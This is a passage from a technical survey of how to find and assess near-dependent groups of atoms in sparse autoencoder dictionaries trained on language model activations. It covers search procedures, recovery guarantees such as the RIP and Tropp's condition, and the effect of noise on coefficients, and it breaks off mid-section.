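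Results about random matrices are more relevant. *Average-case Hardness of RIP Certification* (2016) requires a method to accept most random matrices that have the RIP and never accept one that lacks it. Ding, Kunisky and colleagues (2020) note in *The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property* that random matrices usually have the property for groups of up to about d/ln m atoms, but that certifying it appears to be hard for groups much larger than √d. Ignoring constants, these limits are 92 and 28 atoms for a dictionary of m = 4,096 atoms in d = 768 dimensions. Coherence has a similar limit and can certify groups of at most 31 atoms at this size.

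Once a search finds a near-dependent group, anyone can confirm it from its Gram matrix in microseconds. Proving that a dictionary has no such groups is harder, because a search that finds none may have missed one.

Four procedures require little enough computation for routine use. The amounts of computation given below are rough estimates for 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions. A laptop can perform tens of billions of multiplications per second.

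| Procedure | Input | Output | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour lists | All atoms | One candidate group per atom, with its smallest eigenvalue | 13 billion |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit, five steps | All atoms | Five other atoms for each atom, and the residual distance | 64 billion |
| Pivoted QR, 100 steps | All atoms or a large group | The atoms in order of the volume they add | Under 1 billion |
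| Pruning | A flagged group of 40 atoms | The members that matter | Tens of millions |

### Candidate groups from neighbours and supports

The simplest search relies on pairwise cosines to suggest larger groups:

1. Compute the absolute cosine between every pair of atoms.
2. For each atom, list the atoms with the largest absolute cosines to it.
3. Compute the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix of the atom and its list.
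4. Keep the groups whose smallest eigenvalue is far below the chance level for their size.

This works well for example A, where a_3 has a cosine of 0.70 with both a_1 and a_2. It can easily miss example B, whose five atoms nearly cancel although every cosine is only −0.24. Ranking by signed cosine puts the members of B near the bottom of each other's lists. Ranking by absolute cosine helps, but ordinary neighbours can still rank above them.

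A 2024 post by Bart, Michael and Patrick describes an SAE with 49,152 atoms, trained on the 768-dimensional activations of GPT-2 Small. One atom fires on references to Einstein. Its six closest atoms, which include "physics", "astronomer" and Edison, have cosines of 0.43 to 0.50 with it. If the Einstein atom also belonged to a group like B, none of its four partners would be among these six.

Keeping a longer list of neighbours for each atom and searching it exhaustively is safer. With 200 neighbours per atom, there are 65 million ways to choose four of them, which gives 265 billion groups of five across 4,096 atoms. Checking a billion groups per second would take less than five minutes. In a random dictionary of this size, the lists would include neighbours with cosines down to about 0.07. But the search would still miss a dependence that involves many more atoms, such as an atom that is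 an equal mixture of 99 orthogonal atoms, because no five of those 100 atoms are close to dependent.

Recorded supports can also supply candidate groups. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues used them in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) to find families of related atoms in TopK SAEs trained on embeddings of scientific abstracts. They counted how often each pair of atoms fired on the same abstract, divided by how often one of them fired, and dropped values below 0.1. They built a maximum spanning tree from the rest, which keeps the strongest links that form no loops. They then directed each link from the more frequent atom to the rarer one, which gave families with a general "parent" and more specific "children". Families typically had five to seven members. Computing the Gram eigenvalues of each family would show which ones are near-dependent.

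However, atoms can be near-dependent without firing together. In the astrophysics SAEs, parents fired with their children roughly 7 to 12 times as often as the children fired with each other. If a parent's direction is close to a mixture of its children's directions, few supports will contain all of them. An encoder will also rarely use all three atoms of example A at once, because a_3 is an alternative to the other two. Sampling supports is better suited to finding groups that cause problems within a single code, and it also gives an approximate test of the RIP.

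### Regressing each atom on a few others

Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) builds a group around one atom by looking for what is still missing. Tropp describes it as a way to approximate a signal with a few atoms. To search for near-dependence, one uses an atom a_i as the signal and the other atoms as the dictionary:

1. Set the residual equal to a_i.
2. Find the atom with the largest absolute inner product with the residual, and add it to the list.
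3. Fit a_i to all the atoms on the list by least squares. What remains is the new residual.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list has, say, five atoms, and record the length of the residual each time.
5. Do this for every atom, and keep those with an unusually short residual.

The third step distinguishes OMP from the matching pursuit inside MP-SAE. It makes the residual orthogonal to every atom chosen so far, whereas plain matching pursuit, as *From Flat to Hierarchical* notes, only makes it orthogonal to the most recent one. OMP therefore never picks the same atom twice, and the length of its residual equals the residual distance of a_i within the group.

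In A, starting from a_3, OMP picks a_1 and a_2 and leaves a residual of length 0.1. Starting from a_1, it picks a_3 and then a_2, and leaves 0.14. B takes longer:

| Atoms chosen | Inner product of the newest with the residual | Squared length left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.24 | 0.942 |
| 2 | −0.30 | 0.848 |
| 3 | −0.39 | 0.668 |
| 4 | −0.57 | 0.177 |

The first atom explains only 6% of the squared length, and the fourth explains 49%. The common rule of stopping when the next atom adds little would end this search just before the dependence appears. Running a fixed number of steps and inspecting the whole sequence is safer.

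OMP also handles an atom with many similar neighbours better than a neighbour list does. Once it has chosen "physics" for the Einstein atom, other atoms that overlap with Einstein in the same way have less left to explain. Unrelated atoms can delay the search for partners by only a few steps. In B, the four partners explain 82% of an atom's squared length, which leaves 18% for atoms orthogonal to them. An atom with a cosine above 0.24 explains at least 5.8%, so at most three mutually orthogonal ones can come before the first partner. Seven or eight steps instead of four would therefore be enough in this case.

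OMP can still select the wrong atom if one outside the group overlaps with several of its members. Tropp proves that OMP finds the right atoms for an exact mixture of k atoms if k < (1/μ + 1)/2, where μ is the coherence of the dictionary. For 4,096 random atoms, with a coherence of about 0.19, this guarantee covers mixtures of up to three atoms. If the dictionary contains a pair with a cosine of 0.97, it covers only single atoms. In a trained dictionary, a long residual may therefore mean only that OMP selected the wrong atoms, though a short one is reliable evidence of near-dependence.

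### Ordering atoms by the volume they add

Pivoted QR factorization starts from the opposite end. Instead of looking for atoms that reproduce each other, it repeatedly chooses the atom that the earlier choices reproduce least:

1. Pick the atom with the greatest remaining length. At the start all atoms have length 1, so the choice is arbitrary.
2. Subtract from every other atom its component along the direction just picked.
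3. Record the remaining length of each new pick, and repeat.

These lengths are the heights in the volume formula, and each is at most as large as the one before. A near-dependence usually shows up as a very small height at the end. Pivoted Cholesky factorization produces the same order from the Gram matrix alone. Xu lists pivoted QR among the practical alternatives to an exact search for the set with the largest volume. Civril and Magdon-Ismail show that k picks by this greedy method span at least 1/k! of the largest possible volume. For ten atoms that is one part in 3.6 million, which is a very weak guarantee. A better method for finding large volumes wouldn't necessarily help here. *Efficient volume sampling for row/column subset selection* (2010) shows how to draw groups efficiently with probabilities proportional to their volumes, but this sampling almost never draws a near-dependent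 group.

When applied to a whole dictionary, the factorization is useful only before it reaches 768 picks, because by then no other atom has any length left. After 100 picks, an unrelated atom should still have about 87% of its squared length, so an atom with only 10% left is almost a mixture of the 100 already picked. OMP restricted to those 100 atoms can then show whether a few of them are enough to approximate it.

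The order also doesn't show which atom is redundant. In A, starting with a_1 puts a_3 last, at a height of 0.10, while starting with a_3 puts a_1 or a_2 last, at 0.14. A refinement is to keep swapping a picked atom for an unpicked one as long as this increases the volume. A theorem by Pan, cited by Civril and Magdon-Ismail, implies that once no swap increases the volume, the last height in a group of n atoms with n − 1 picked is at most √n times the length of the shortest combination. A near-dependence therefore shows up as a small last height. The limit is 0.12 in A and 0.45 in B, close to the actual last heights of 0.10 and 0.42.

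### Pruning a flagged group

These searches often return groups with unrelated members. The eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue shows which atoms to try removing:

1. Compute the smallest eigenvalue λ and its eigenvector.
2. Remove the atom with the smallest absolute weight v in the eigenvector.
3. Recompute the smallest eigenvalue. If it is still low, go back to step 1. If it has jumped, restore the atom and stop.

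Removing an atom with a small weight can't do much damage. The old shortest combination without that atom has length at most √λ + |v|, and its squared weights add up to 1 − v². The new smallest eigenvalue is therefore at most

(√λ + |v|)² / (1 − v²).

If λ is 0.005 and v is 0.02, this is 0.008. In B, by contrast, every atom has a weight of 0.447. Removing any one of them raises the smallest eigenvalue from 0.04 to 0.28, so the procedure correctly keeps all five.

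The result approximates what Tillmann and Pfetsch call a circuit, a dependent set that becomes independent if you remove any one member. But a circuit may not be the smallest dependent set in the group, and removing features in a different order can produce a different circuit.

Pruning also helps when a group contains two dependences. In the earlier example of two copies of A, the eigenvector had substantial weights on all six atoms. Removing a_1 breaks the first triple, but the second keeps the smallest eigenvalue near 0.005. The next eigenvector has almost no weight on a_2 and a_3, so we remove them too, leaving a_4, a_5 and a_6. To recover the first triple, we can remove a_6 from the original group and prune again. The smallest eigenvalue should decide when to stop, because a rule that removed only atoms with small weights would have kept a_1, whose weight was 0.35.

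A search can start from any member of a near-dependent group, so the same group may appear several times. O'Neill and colleagues had a similar problem with their feature families, and removed duplicates when the shared members made up more than 60% of the two families combined.

### Meta-SAEs

The best-known attempt to write atoms as sparse combinations of other directions uses a second SAE instead of a regression. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a meta-SAE on the GPT-2 Small dictionary, using each of its 49,152 atoms as a training example. The meta-SAE has 2,304 directions, called meta-latents, and an average of four are active per atom. It explained 55% of the variance of the atoms, while four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 8%, by the chance estimate derived below.

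Many of the decompositions make sense. The Einstein atom breaks down into directions for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with E. To test this on more atoms, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of an atom's meta-latents and asked it to pick the atom's description from five options. The model chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 atoms, compared with 20% for guessing.

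These results show that the atoms share a lot of structure, but not that the dictionary contains near-dependent groups. One reason is that the meta-latents form a separate dictionary from the one they explain. They resemble the atoms of a smaller SAE. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent with the closest atom from an ordinary SAE of similar size and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse.

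The other reason is that the meta-latents leave 45% of the variance unexplained. Suppose five atoms were mixtures of the same four meta-latents, but each also had its own remainder with a squared length of 0.45, orthogonal to everything else. The shared parts would be exactly dependent. But any combination of the five atoms with squared weights adding up to 1 would have a squared length of at least 0.45, because the remainders don't cancel. Real remainders may overlap, and some atoms are surely much better explained than the average, so near-dependent groups may well exist, but the meta-SAE doesn't identify them.

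It would also be a poor tool for finding groups like B, because its coefficients cannot be negative, and the best approximation of one atom in B gives each of the other four a weight of −0.86. The direct test is to run OMP within the 49,152 atoms, allowing coefficients of either sign. Bart and colleagues suggest a related regression, from the atoms of a large SAE onto those of a smaller one. They also found that meta-latents and cosines relate atoms differently. When they linked atoms that shared a meta-latent, and separately linked atoms that were close to the same atom of a smaller SAE, the two networks had equally many links but only 29% in common.

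*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) turns the meta-SAE into a training penalty. While the main SAE trains, a meta-SAE learns to reconstruct its atoms, and each atom adds a penalty of exp(−error/σ²) to the main SAE's loss, where the error is the squared distance between the atom and its reconstruction. The penalty is therefore largest for atoms that are easy to reconstruct. On GPT-2 Large, with 20,480 atoms, the best setting lowered the average correlation between the firing of two atoms by 7.5% and raised an automated interpretability score by 7.6%, but increased the reconstruction error by 9.3%.

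The penalty may reduce correlated firing by less than 7.5%. That figure uses a baseline with an average correlation of 0.00227, but four other SAEs trained without the penalty averaged 0.00215, which would make the reduction about 2%. The strongest penalty raised the correlation by about 3% and the error by 13% to 20%. Levinson attributes this to the penalty forcing directions apart even when the data share structure. Correlated firing is only an indirect measure of dependence between decoder directions, so comparing Gram eigenvalues before and after training would better test whether the penalty removes near-dependent groups.

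### How much a search explains by chance

Any search that picks the best of thousands of atoms will explain something, even if the atoms are unrelated. The cosine between a fixed atom and a random direction is roughly normal with variance 1/d. The probability that its square exceeds t/d falls roughly as e^(−t/2), so among m atoms the largest value occurs near the point where m e^(−t/2) = 1, or t = 2 ln m. The best single match therefore explains about

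2 ln(m) / d

of an atom's squared length. For m = 4,096 and d = 768, this is 0.022. After one step of OMP, the residual is again an almost random direction relative to the other atoms, so each further atom adds a similar amount as long as the list is short.

The formula gives slightly high values at this size. A more exact calculation gives about 0.019 for the first atom and 0.08 for five atoms together, where the formula gives 0.11. The examples are easy to tell apart with either calculation. Two atoms explain 99% of a_3 in A, where chance would give about 4%. Four atoms explain 82% of each atom in B and 13% in B', where chance would give 6% to 9%.

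The chance level depends on the dictionary. For the 49,152 atoms in 768 dimensions, it is 2.8% per atom, so the "physics" atom, which explains 25% of the Einstein atom, is at about nine times the chance level. If a dictionary's 4,096 atoms occupied only 200 dimensions, the level would be 8.3%, and five unrelated atoms would explain about a third of another.

The safest baseline is therefore a control dictionary that goes through the same search. Random directions are the easiest to generate, but a shuffled dictionary is better. It is made by rotating the atoms onto their principal axes, shuffling the values on each axis among the atoms, and scaling every atom back to length 1. This roughly preserves how the atoms spread over the dimensions but breaks up the specific combinations of values within them. If 300 atoms in the real dictionary and 3 in the shuffled one have a residual below some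 limit, about 1% of the 300 were probably flagged by chance.

Fixed cut-offs mislead because they don't account for these differences, and because the same cosine can mean different things in different models. Leask and colleagues inserted atoms from larger SAEs into smaller ones to see which added new information. To separate new atoms from redundant ones, they used a cosine threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma Scope. Chance doesn't explain the gap, since the highest cosines expected by chance would be only about 0.13 for GPT-2 and 0.09 for Gemma Scope.

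Even within one model, the boundary is blurred. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask describe their threshold of 0.7 as somewhat arbitrary. It misclassified about one in five of the 1,536 atoms they inserted into a 768-atom SAE, as 281 atoms above the threshold still improved the reconstruction and 29 below it made the reconstruction worse.

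## When the coefficients of a near-dependent group can be recovered

A near-dependent group matters to a user only if it makes the code unreliable, which can happen in two ways. Even if we know which atoms are active, noise in the activation can change their coefficients a lot. Usually we don't know which atoms are active, so an encoder can also pick the wrong ones. A group can cause one of these problems without the other. In example A, a_3 is nearly an equal mixture of the orthogonal atoms a_1 and a_2. If we know that only a_1 and a_2 are active, their coefficients are stable, but telling that pair apart from a_3 is much harder.

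### Noise when the active atoms are known

Suppose that the atoms in S are active with coefficients z, and that the activation, after subtracting the offset, is

x = D_S z + e,

where e is independent noise with variance σ² in each of the d coordinates. The least-squares estimate of the coefficients is

ẑ = G_S^-1 D_S^T x = z + G_S^-1 D_S^T e.

The error is G_S^-1 D_S^T e, and its covariance matrix is σ² G_S^-1 D_S^T D_S G_S^-1 = σ² G_S^-1. The diagonal entries of this matrix are σ² times the variance inflation factors. Adding them up gives the expected total squared error:

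σ² × trace(G_S^-1) = σ² × (1/λ_1 + 1/λ_2 + … + 1/λ_n).

If all three atoms of A are active, this is 201σ², compared with 3σ² for three orthogonal atoms. With five active atoms, it is 28σ² for B, where every cosine is −0.24, and 5.8σ² for B', where every cosine is +0.24, compared with 5σ² for five orthogonal atoms.

The noise estimated earlier for the TopK SAE of Nelson and colleagues was about 0.015 per dimension, with coefficients of about 0.16. At that noise level, the typical total error in A is 0.21, so the noise would obscure the coefficients.

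Noise causes the largest error when it points along the shortest combination. Noise of length ε in that direction causes a squared error of ε²/λ_n, which is 200ε² in A. Random noise of the same length spreads over all 768 dimensions and causes an expected squared error of 0.26ε². An SAE's reconstruction error contains structure that the SAE systematically misses, so it isn't random, but it isn't chosen to cause the largest error either. Its effect could lie anywhere between these two figures.

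Most of the error is in one combination of coefficients. In A, 99% of the expected squared error lies along the eigenvector (0.5, 0.5, −0.707), where the coefficients of a_1 and a_2 rise as that of a_3 falls. The difference z_1 − z_2 has a variance of 2σ², the same as if the atoms were orthogonal. We can therefore still tell whether a_1 or a_2 has the larger coefficient in an activation, but not how large a_3's coefficient is.

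### Telling two supports apart

Now suppose we don't know the support. In A, the code (1, 1, 0) produces the input a_1 + a_2, which has length 1.414. The code (0, 0, 1.407) produces an input only 0.141 away, which is 10% of that length. Yet each support is well conditioned on its own, since the Gram matrix of {a_1, a_2} is the identity and a_3 is a single atom.

The difficulty appears only when we combine the two supports. Let z and z' be codes with supports S and T. Their difference z − z' has non-zero entries only on the union of S and T, so the definition of the smallest eigenvalue gives

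|Dz − Dz'| ≥ √λ_min(S ∪ T) × |z − z'|.

In A, the union contains all three atoms and has a smallest eigenvalue of 0.005. The codes are 2.0 apart, so the inputs are guaranteed to be at least 0.141 apart, which is also their actual distance. If each code has k active atoms, we therefore have to examine groups of up to 2k atoms.

For the SAE of Nelson and colleagues, the coefficients are smaller and the two inputs would be only 0.022 apart. A decoder that chose between only these two codes by picking the one with the nearer input would be wrong about 22% of the time at the estimated noise level. If a_3 were orthogonal to a_1 and a_2, the same decoder would almost never be wrong.

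### When a code is unique

Without noise, the question is whether two different codes with k atoms can give exactly the same input. By the subtraction argument from the beginning, they cannot if the smallest dependent set has more than 2k atoms. The size of that set is the spark, and the converse also holds, so every code with k atoms is unique if and only if

k < spark / 2.

Tropp credits this rule to Donoho and Elad and to Gribonval and Nielsen. Conversely, if the spark is at most 2k, we can split the smallest dependent set into two parts of at most k atoms each. Moving one part to the other side of the equation gives one input with two codes.

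For 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the spark is 769, so codes with up to 384 atoms are unique. But unique codes can still produce similar inputs. The three atoms of A are independent, so every code on them is unique, including the two whose inputs are only 10% apart.

Coherence gives a version of the rule that is easy to check. Since the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ, every code with k atoms is unique if

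k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2.

In A this limit is 1.2, so coherence guarantees uniqueness only for single atoms. With 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the coherence can't fall below the Welch bound of 0.0325, so the guarantee covers at most 15 active atoms. The SAE of Nelson and colleagues has this size and uses 40 active atoms. Exceeding the limit doesn't make a code ambiguous, because the test is conservative.

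### The restricted isometry property

The restricted isometry property (RIP), which keeps the Gram eigenvalues of small groups between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, adds a margin for noise. If it holds for all groups of up to 2k atoms (order 2k), the inequality for two supports becomes

|z − z'| ≤ |Dz − Dz'| / √(1 − δ)

for any two codes with k atoms. Equal inputs then imply equal codes, and similar inputs imply similar codes. In A, δ is 0.70 for order 2 and 0.995 for order 3. The inputs of two different single-atom codes are therefore at least 0.54 times as far apart as the codes, but once codes can have two atoms this factor drops to 0.07.

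The RIP also makes recovery computationally feasible. Searching all supports takes too long when k is large. Basis pursuit instead chooses, among all codes that reproduce the input exactly, the one with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. Suppose it returned a wrong code. Any weight this code added outside the true support would have to be offset by at least as large a reduction inside it, because otherwise its sum would exceed the true code's. At least half of the absolute difference between the two codes would therefore fall on the k atoms of the true support. But if δ is small enough, two codes whose difference is that concentrated can't both reproduce the input exactly, so the returned code must be the true one.

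Shi and colleagues state that this approach needs a number of dimensions proportional to k ln(m/k) for suitable random dictionaries. With k = 40 and m = 4,096, k ln(m/k) is about 185, so 768 dimensions could be enough, depending on the constant of proportionality.

An SAE's encoder is simpler than basis pursuit, since it applies one fixed linear map and then sets small values to zero. For a linear map alone, the same survey reports a result by Garg and colleagues that the required number of dimensions grows almost as fast as k², which is 1,600 here. The result doesn't cover encoders that also remove small values, and it requires accuracy on every sparse input. Still, it suggests that an SAE's encoder could fail to recover the coefficients even when its dictionary allows recovery.

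In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) use the lower bound in this property as part of a theory of language model activations. They assume that the activations are sparse sums of true feature directions, and that every combination of up to 2k directions is at least γ times as long as its weight vector. They prove that if the features also occur in sufficiently varied combinations, any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many active atoms.

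Under this postulate, the true features contain no near-dependent group of up to 2k directions whose smallest eigenvalue is below γ². But finding such a group in an SAE doesn't refute the theory, because the SAE may have learned directions that are not the true features.

### Tropp's exact recovery condition

The RIP covers all supports at once. Tropp's exact recovery condition concerns a single support S, and so shows which codes are at risk. For each atom a_j outside S, take its best approximation by the atoms in S and add up the absolute weights. The condition requires this total to be below 1 for every outside atom:

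|G_S^-1 D_S^T a_j|_1 < 1 for all j outside S,

where |·|_1 is the sum of absolute values. If it holds, both orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) and basis pursuit recover every input built from the atoms in S.

For OMP, the proof follows the residual r. At the start r is the input itself, which lies in the span of S, and it stays there as long as OMP picks only atoms from S. Write an outside atom as a_j = w_1 a_1 + … + w_k a_k plus a part orthogonal to that span. The orthogonal part has no inner product with r, so

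|a_j · r| = |w_1 (a_1 · r) + … + w_k (a_k · r)| ≤ (|w_1| + … + |w_k|) × (the largest |a_i · r| in S).

If the weights add up to less than 1, some atom in S always has a larger inner product with the residual than a_j does. OMP therefore picks an atom from S at every step. It never picks the same one twice, so it has found them all after k steps.

For basis pursuit, any other code for the same input can be turned into a code on S by replacing each outside atom with its approximation by atoms in S. The input lies in the span of S, so the replacement leaves it unchanged, but each outside atom's coefficient turns into coefficients with a smaller absolute total. The code on S therefore has the smallest absolute total of any code for that input.

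In A, the condition fails for the support {a_1, a_2}, because the best approximation of a_3 by a_1 and a_2 has weights of 0.7036 each, which add up to 1.41. It holds for the support {a_3}, because the best approximation of a_1 or a_2 by a_3 has a single weight of 0.70. An encoder can therefore reliably recover a_3 from inputs built from a_3 alone, but it may use a_3 in place of a_1 and a_2 when the input is built from those two.

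Whether OMP makes this mistake depends on the coefficients. When z_1 and z_2 are positive, it picks a_3 first if the smaller coefficient is more than 42% of the larger. With a_1 + a_2 as input, it picks a_3 and then one of the other two, leaving a residual of length 0.14. A third step would add the missing atom and give a_3 a coefficient of exactly zero, so a few extra steps can correct a wrong choice. But this requires solving for all three coefficients together, which brings back the noise amplification of 201.

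Tropp shows that if codes with k atoms are unique but the condition fails for a support of that size, OMP fails on some inputs built on that support. Basis pursuit can still succeed. It succeeds trivially in A, because three independent atoms allow only one exact code.

To cover all supports of size k, one can bound the total weight using the Babel function, the largest sum of absolute cosines between one atom and a given number of others. The total is at most Babel(k)/(1 − Babel(k − 1)), so the condition holds whenever Babel(k − 1) + Babel(k) < 1. For the five-atom examples, the total weight of an outside atom is as follows:

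| Active atoms | Total in B | Total in B' | Babel bound for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1.38 | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 3.43 | 0.56 | 3.43 |

B passes for up to two active atoms, and B' passes for all sizes. The bound is the same for both because their absolute cosines are the same.

The guarantee is weaker for an encoder that takes the inner product of the input with every atom and keeps the k largest in one pass. An active atom's inner product is at least z_min − (k − 1)μ z_max, where z_min and z_max are the smallest and largest active coefficients, and an inactive atom's is at most kμ z_max. The encoder therefore finds the right support if

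k < (1 + z_min / (μ z_max)) / 2.

If the weakest coefficient is a quarter of the strongest, the limit for 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions drops from 15 to 4. Trained encoders can exceed this limit because their weights don't have to equal the decoder directions.

### Inputs that are not exactly sparse

Exact recovery also assumes that the input is exactly sparse. Tropp calls this assumption "completely academic" because inputs with an exact code of fewer than d atoms occupy zero volume in the space. For arbitrary inputs, he proves that if Babel(k) is at most 1/3, OMP with k atoms leaves an error at most √(1 + 6k) times the smallest error possible with k atoms. With 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, this condition can hold only for k up to 10, where the factor is 7.8. The bound also covers only the reconstruction error, and a near-dependent group can have a good reconstruction with a wrong code.

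Once we tolerate some reconstruction error, a penalty on the size of the coefficients favours particular codes. Suppose an encoder minimizes half the squared error plus a penalty λ times the total of the absolute coefficients, a method that statisticians call the lasso. As long as all three atoms of A have positive coefficients, the penalty shifts the least-squares solution by −λ G_S^-1 (1, 1, 1). For the input a_1 + a_2 the result is

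(1 − 29.6λ, 1 − 29.6λ, 40.7λ).

A single coefficient of about 1.4 on a_3 incurs a smaller penalty than coefficients of 1 on both a_1 and a_2, so any positive penalty activates a_3. At λ = 0.034, the coefficients of a_1 and a_2 reach zero. With orthogonal atoms, the same penalty would only shrink each coefficient by 0.034.

Chaudhry and colleagues set out the standard conditions under which the lasso finds the right support. One limits the total weight of each inactive atom, the quantity in Tropp's condition, to slightly less than 1. Another requires the weakest true coefficient to exceed the largest error from noise plus λ times the largest absolute row sum of G_S^-1. If all three atoms of A are active, that row sum is 241, compared with 1 for orthogonal atoms.

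The problem remains if we look for the sparsest code instead. Tseng (2009), in *Further results on stable recovery of sparse overcomplete representations*, gives an example in which the distance between the sparsest code and the code with the smallest total coefficient magnitude grows without bound as the coherence approaches 1. In this example, all but one of the atoms are orthogonal to each other, and the remaining atom is nearly parallel to one of them.

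For example, let u be an equal mixture of nine orthogonal atoms, let p be a tenth atom orthogonal to them, and let q = −0.995p + 0.1u. Then u has one code with nine coefficients of 0.33, which add up to 3, and another with only two coefficients, 9.95 on p and 10 on q, whose contributions almost cancel. The second code is sparser, but anyone who reads p and q as strongly present concepts would be badly misled.

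Tseng also proves that, if the coherence is low enough, the error in the code is at most a fixed multiple of the noise, both for OMP and for minimizing the total of the coefficients. These guarantees hold even for the worst dictionary with a given coherence. Tseng points out that for random dictionaries, stable recovery is likely with many more active atoms.

### An experiment with a known dictionary

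Researchers don't know the true features of a language model, so they test recovery on artificial data. Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, built signals of 1,000 time steps from ten cosine waves of different frequencies, each 99 steps long. A wave could appear at any position, so each shifted copy acts as a separate atom. Shifted copies of one wave have a coherence of 0.98, so the coherence rule allows 1.01 active coefficients per window of 99 steps. For waves of different frequencies, the coherence is 0.31 and the limit is 2.1.

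They started with a dictionary whose cosine similarity to the true waves was 0.33 and measured the similarity after training. The experiment therefore tests whether training finds the right atoms, which is a harder task than finding the code on a known dictionary. A selection of the results, averaged over five runs:

| Different waves per signal | Positions of each wave | Active coefficients per window | Final similarity |
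|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.19 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 2 | 1.39 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.38 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 16 | 4.75 | 0.56 |

Similarity stayed between 0.82 and 0.94 below the stricter limit and fell to 0.56 far above it. Tolooshams and colleagues also note that repeating the same wave did more harm than adding different ones, as expected if overlap causes the confusion. The clearest comparison is between the third and fourth rows, but the difference of 0.07 is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.13 to 0.15.

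The overall decline fits the coherence rule, but crowded signals might be harder to learn from at any coherence. Repeating the experiment with the same crowding and less similar copies would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Non-negative codes

The results so far mostly allow coefficients of either sign, but most SAEs allow only non-negative ones, and this restriction rules out many of the competing codes. With non-negative codes, the only way to split a dependence is to put its positive weights on one side and its negative weights on the other. Two different codes with at most k atoms each can therefore give the same input only if some dependence has at most k positive and at most k negative weights.

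Restricting codes to non-negative values helps in near-dependent example B but not in A. In A, the short combination has mixed signs, so both competing codes are already non-negative. In B, all five weights have the same sign. With signed coefficients, a_1 + a_2 is close to −a_3 − a_4 − a_5, and the two inputs differ by 36%. The restriction excludes −a_3 − a_4 − a_5, leaving only the confusion between all five atoms being active together and none being active.

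Tropp's condition relaxes in a similar way. Basis pursuit with non-negative coefficients succeeds if the signed weights of each outside atom add up to less than 1. To see why, let y be the vector in the span of S that has an inner product of 1 with every atom in S. An outside atom's inner product with y is then the sum of its signed weights. The coefficients of any non-negative code for x therefore add up to at least x · y, and only codes that use only atoms in S reach that value. With four active atoms in B, the absolute weights add up to 3.43 but the signed weights to −3.43, so recovery succeeds. In A the signed sum is still 1.41, so the condition is not met.

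Near-opposite atoms benefit most. Shi and colleagues analyze the extreme case, in which two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, which makes their Gram matrix singular. Each feature is independently present with probability p. A decoder that treats positive values as one feature and negative values as the other makes a mistake only when both are present, because they then cancel. For p = 0.01, this decoder explains 99% of the variance of each feature, while the best linear decoder explains 50% for any p.

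### Atoms that don't fire together

Noise amplification depends only on the active atoms. Chaudhry and colleagues write the conditions for a lasso solution with a given support as a system of linear equations. For any positive penalty, this system has a unique solution exactly when the Gram matrix of the active atoms is invertible, regardless of how the inactive atoms are related. Suppose a_1 and a_2 are active and orthogonal, and two inactive atoms are identical to each other and orthogonal to a_1 and a_2. The Gram matrix of the identical pair is singular, but this does not affect the coefficients of a_1 and a_2.

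An encoder can mistakenly choose an inactive atom that lies close to the span of the active ones. When a_1 and a_2 are active in A and a_3 is not, a_3 is the atom the encoder is likely to choose by mistake. This can happen even if the three atoms are never active together. Finding that the members of a near-dependent group are never co-active therefore rules out problems that require all of them to be active at once, but it may be a symptom of this substitution.

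Knowing that certain supports don't occur helps more. If no two atoms of A are ever active on the same input, the only codes to compare are those with one atom each. The smallest eigenvalue of any pair is at least 0.30, so these codes are easy to tell apart. In general, we only need the smallest eigenvalues for unions of two supports that occur, which can be far fewer than all groups of 2k atoms.

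### Recovering the group's contribution

Even when the individual coefficients are unreliable, we can often recover what the group adds to the activation as a whole, the vector D_S z. Its least-squares estimate is

D_S ẑ = D_S z + D_S G_S^-1 D_S^T e.

The matrix in front of e is the projection onto the span of the group, so the error is the part of the noise that lies in that span. Its expected squared length is nσ² for any group of n independent atoms. In A this is 3σ², compared with 201σ² for the coefficients. Choosing the wrong support also does little harm, because the codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1.407) contribute vectors that differ by only 10%.

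This quantity is a vector, not the total of the coefficients. In B, the total is the least reliable combination because raising all five coefficients together barely changes the activation. Its variance is 125σ², compared with 5σ² for orthogonal atoms.

In the earlier example, a_1 stood for French text, a_2 for legal text and a_3 for French law. Removing the contributions of all three removes the French legal content whichever code the encoder produced, but it also removes ordinary French text and legal texts in other languages.

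More data can't always restore the finer distinction. Peng and colleagues note that no method can separate two features that always occur together in the data.

The group must include every active atom that takes part in the dependence. If all three atoms of A are active and we estimate only the joint contribution of a_1 and a_2, the expected squared error is 101σ², because part of that contribution can still move to a_3. Before relying on a group's contribution, it is worth adding the other active atoms one at a time and checking whether any lies close to the group's span.

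## Conditioning measured on features that fire together

Whether a near-dependent group causes trouble depends on which atoms fire on the same inputs, which an SAE's codes record. Shi and colleagues note that a recovery guarantee carries over to a trained network only if someone checks that the network has the property the guarantee requires. A large dictionary has too many groups of atoms to check them all, but checking the groups that fire together in the data takes little compute, and researchers published several such measurements in 2026.

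### The RIP on observed supports

The ordinary RIP covers every group of up to 2k atoms. Nelson and colleagues restrict it to unions of the supports of two randomly chosen inputs. The dictionary has the approximate RIP at level δ if the Gram eigenvalues of every such union lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. However, this condition covers only one data distribution, and other atoms may fire together on other texts.

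Their score for a set S of n atoms is the mean squared deviation of the eigenvalues from 1:
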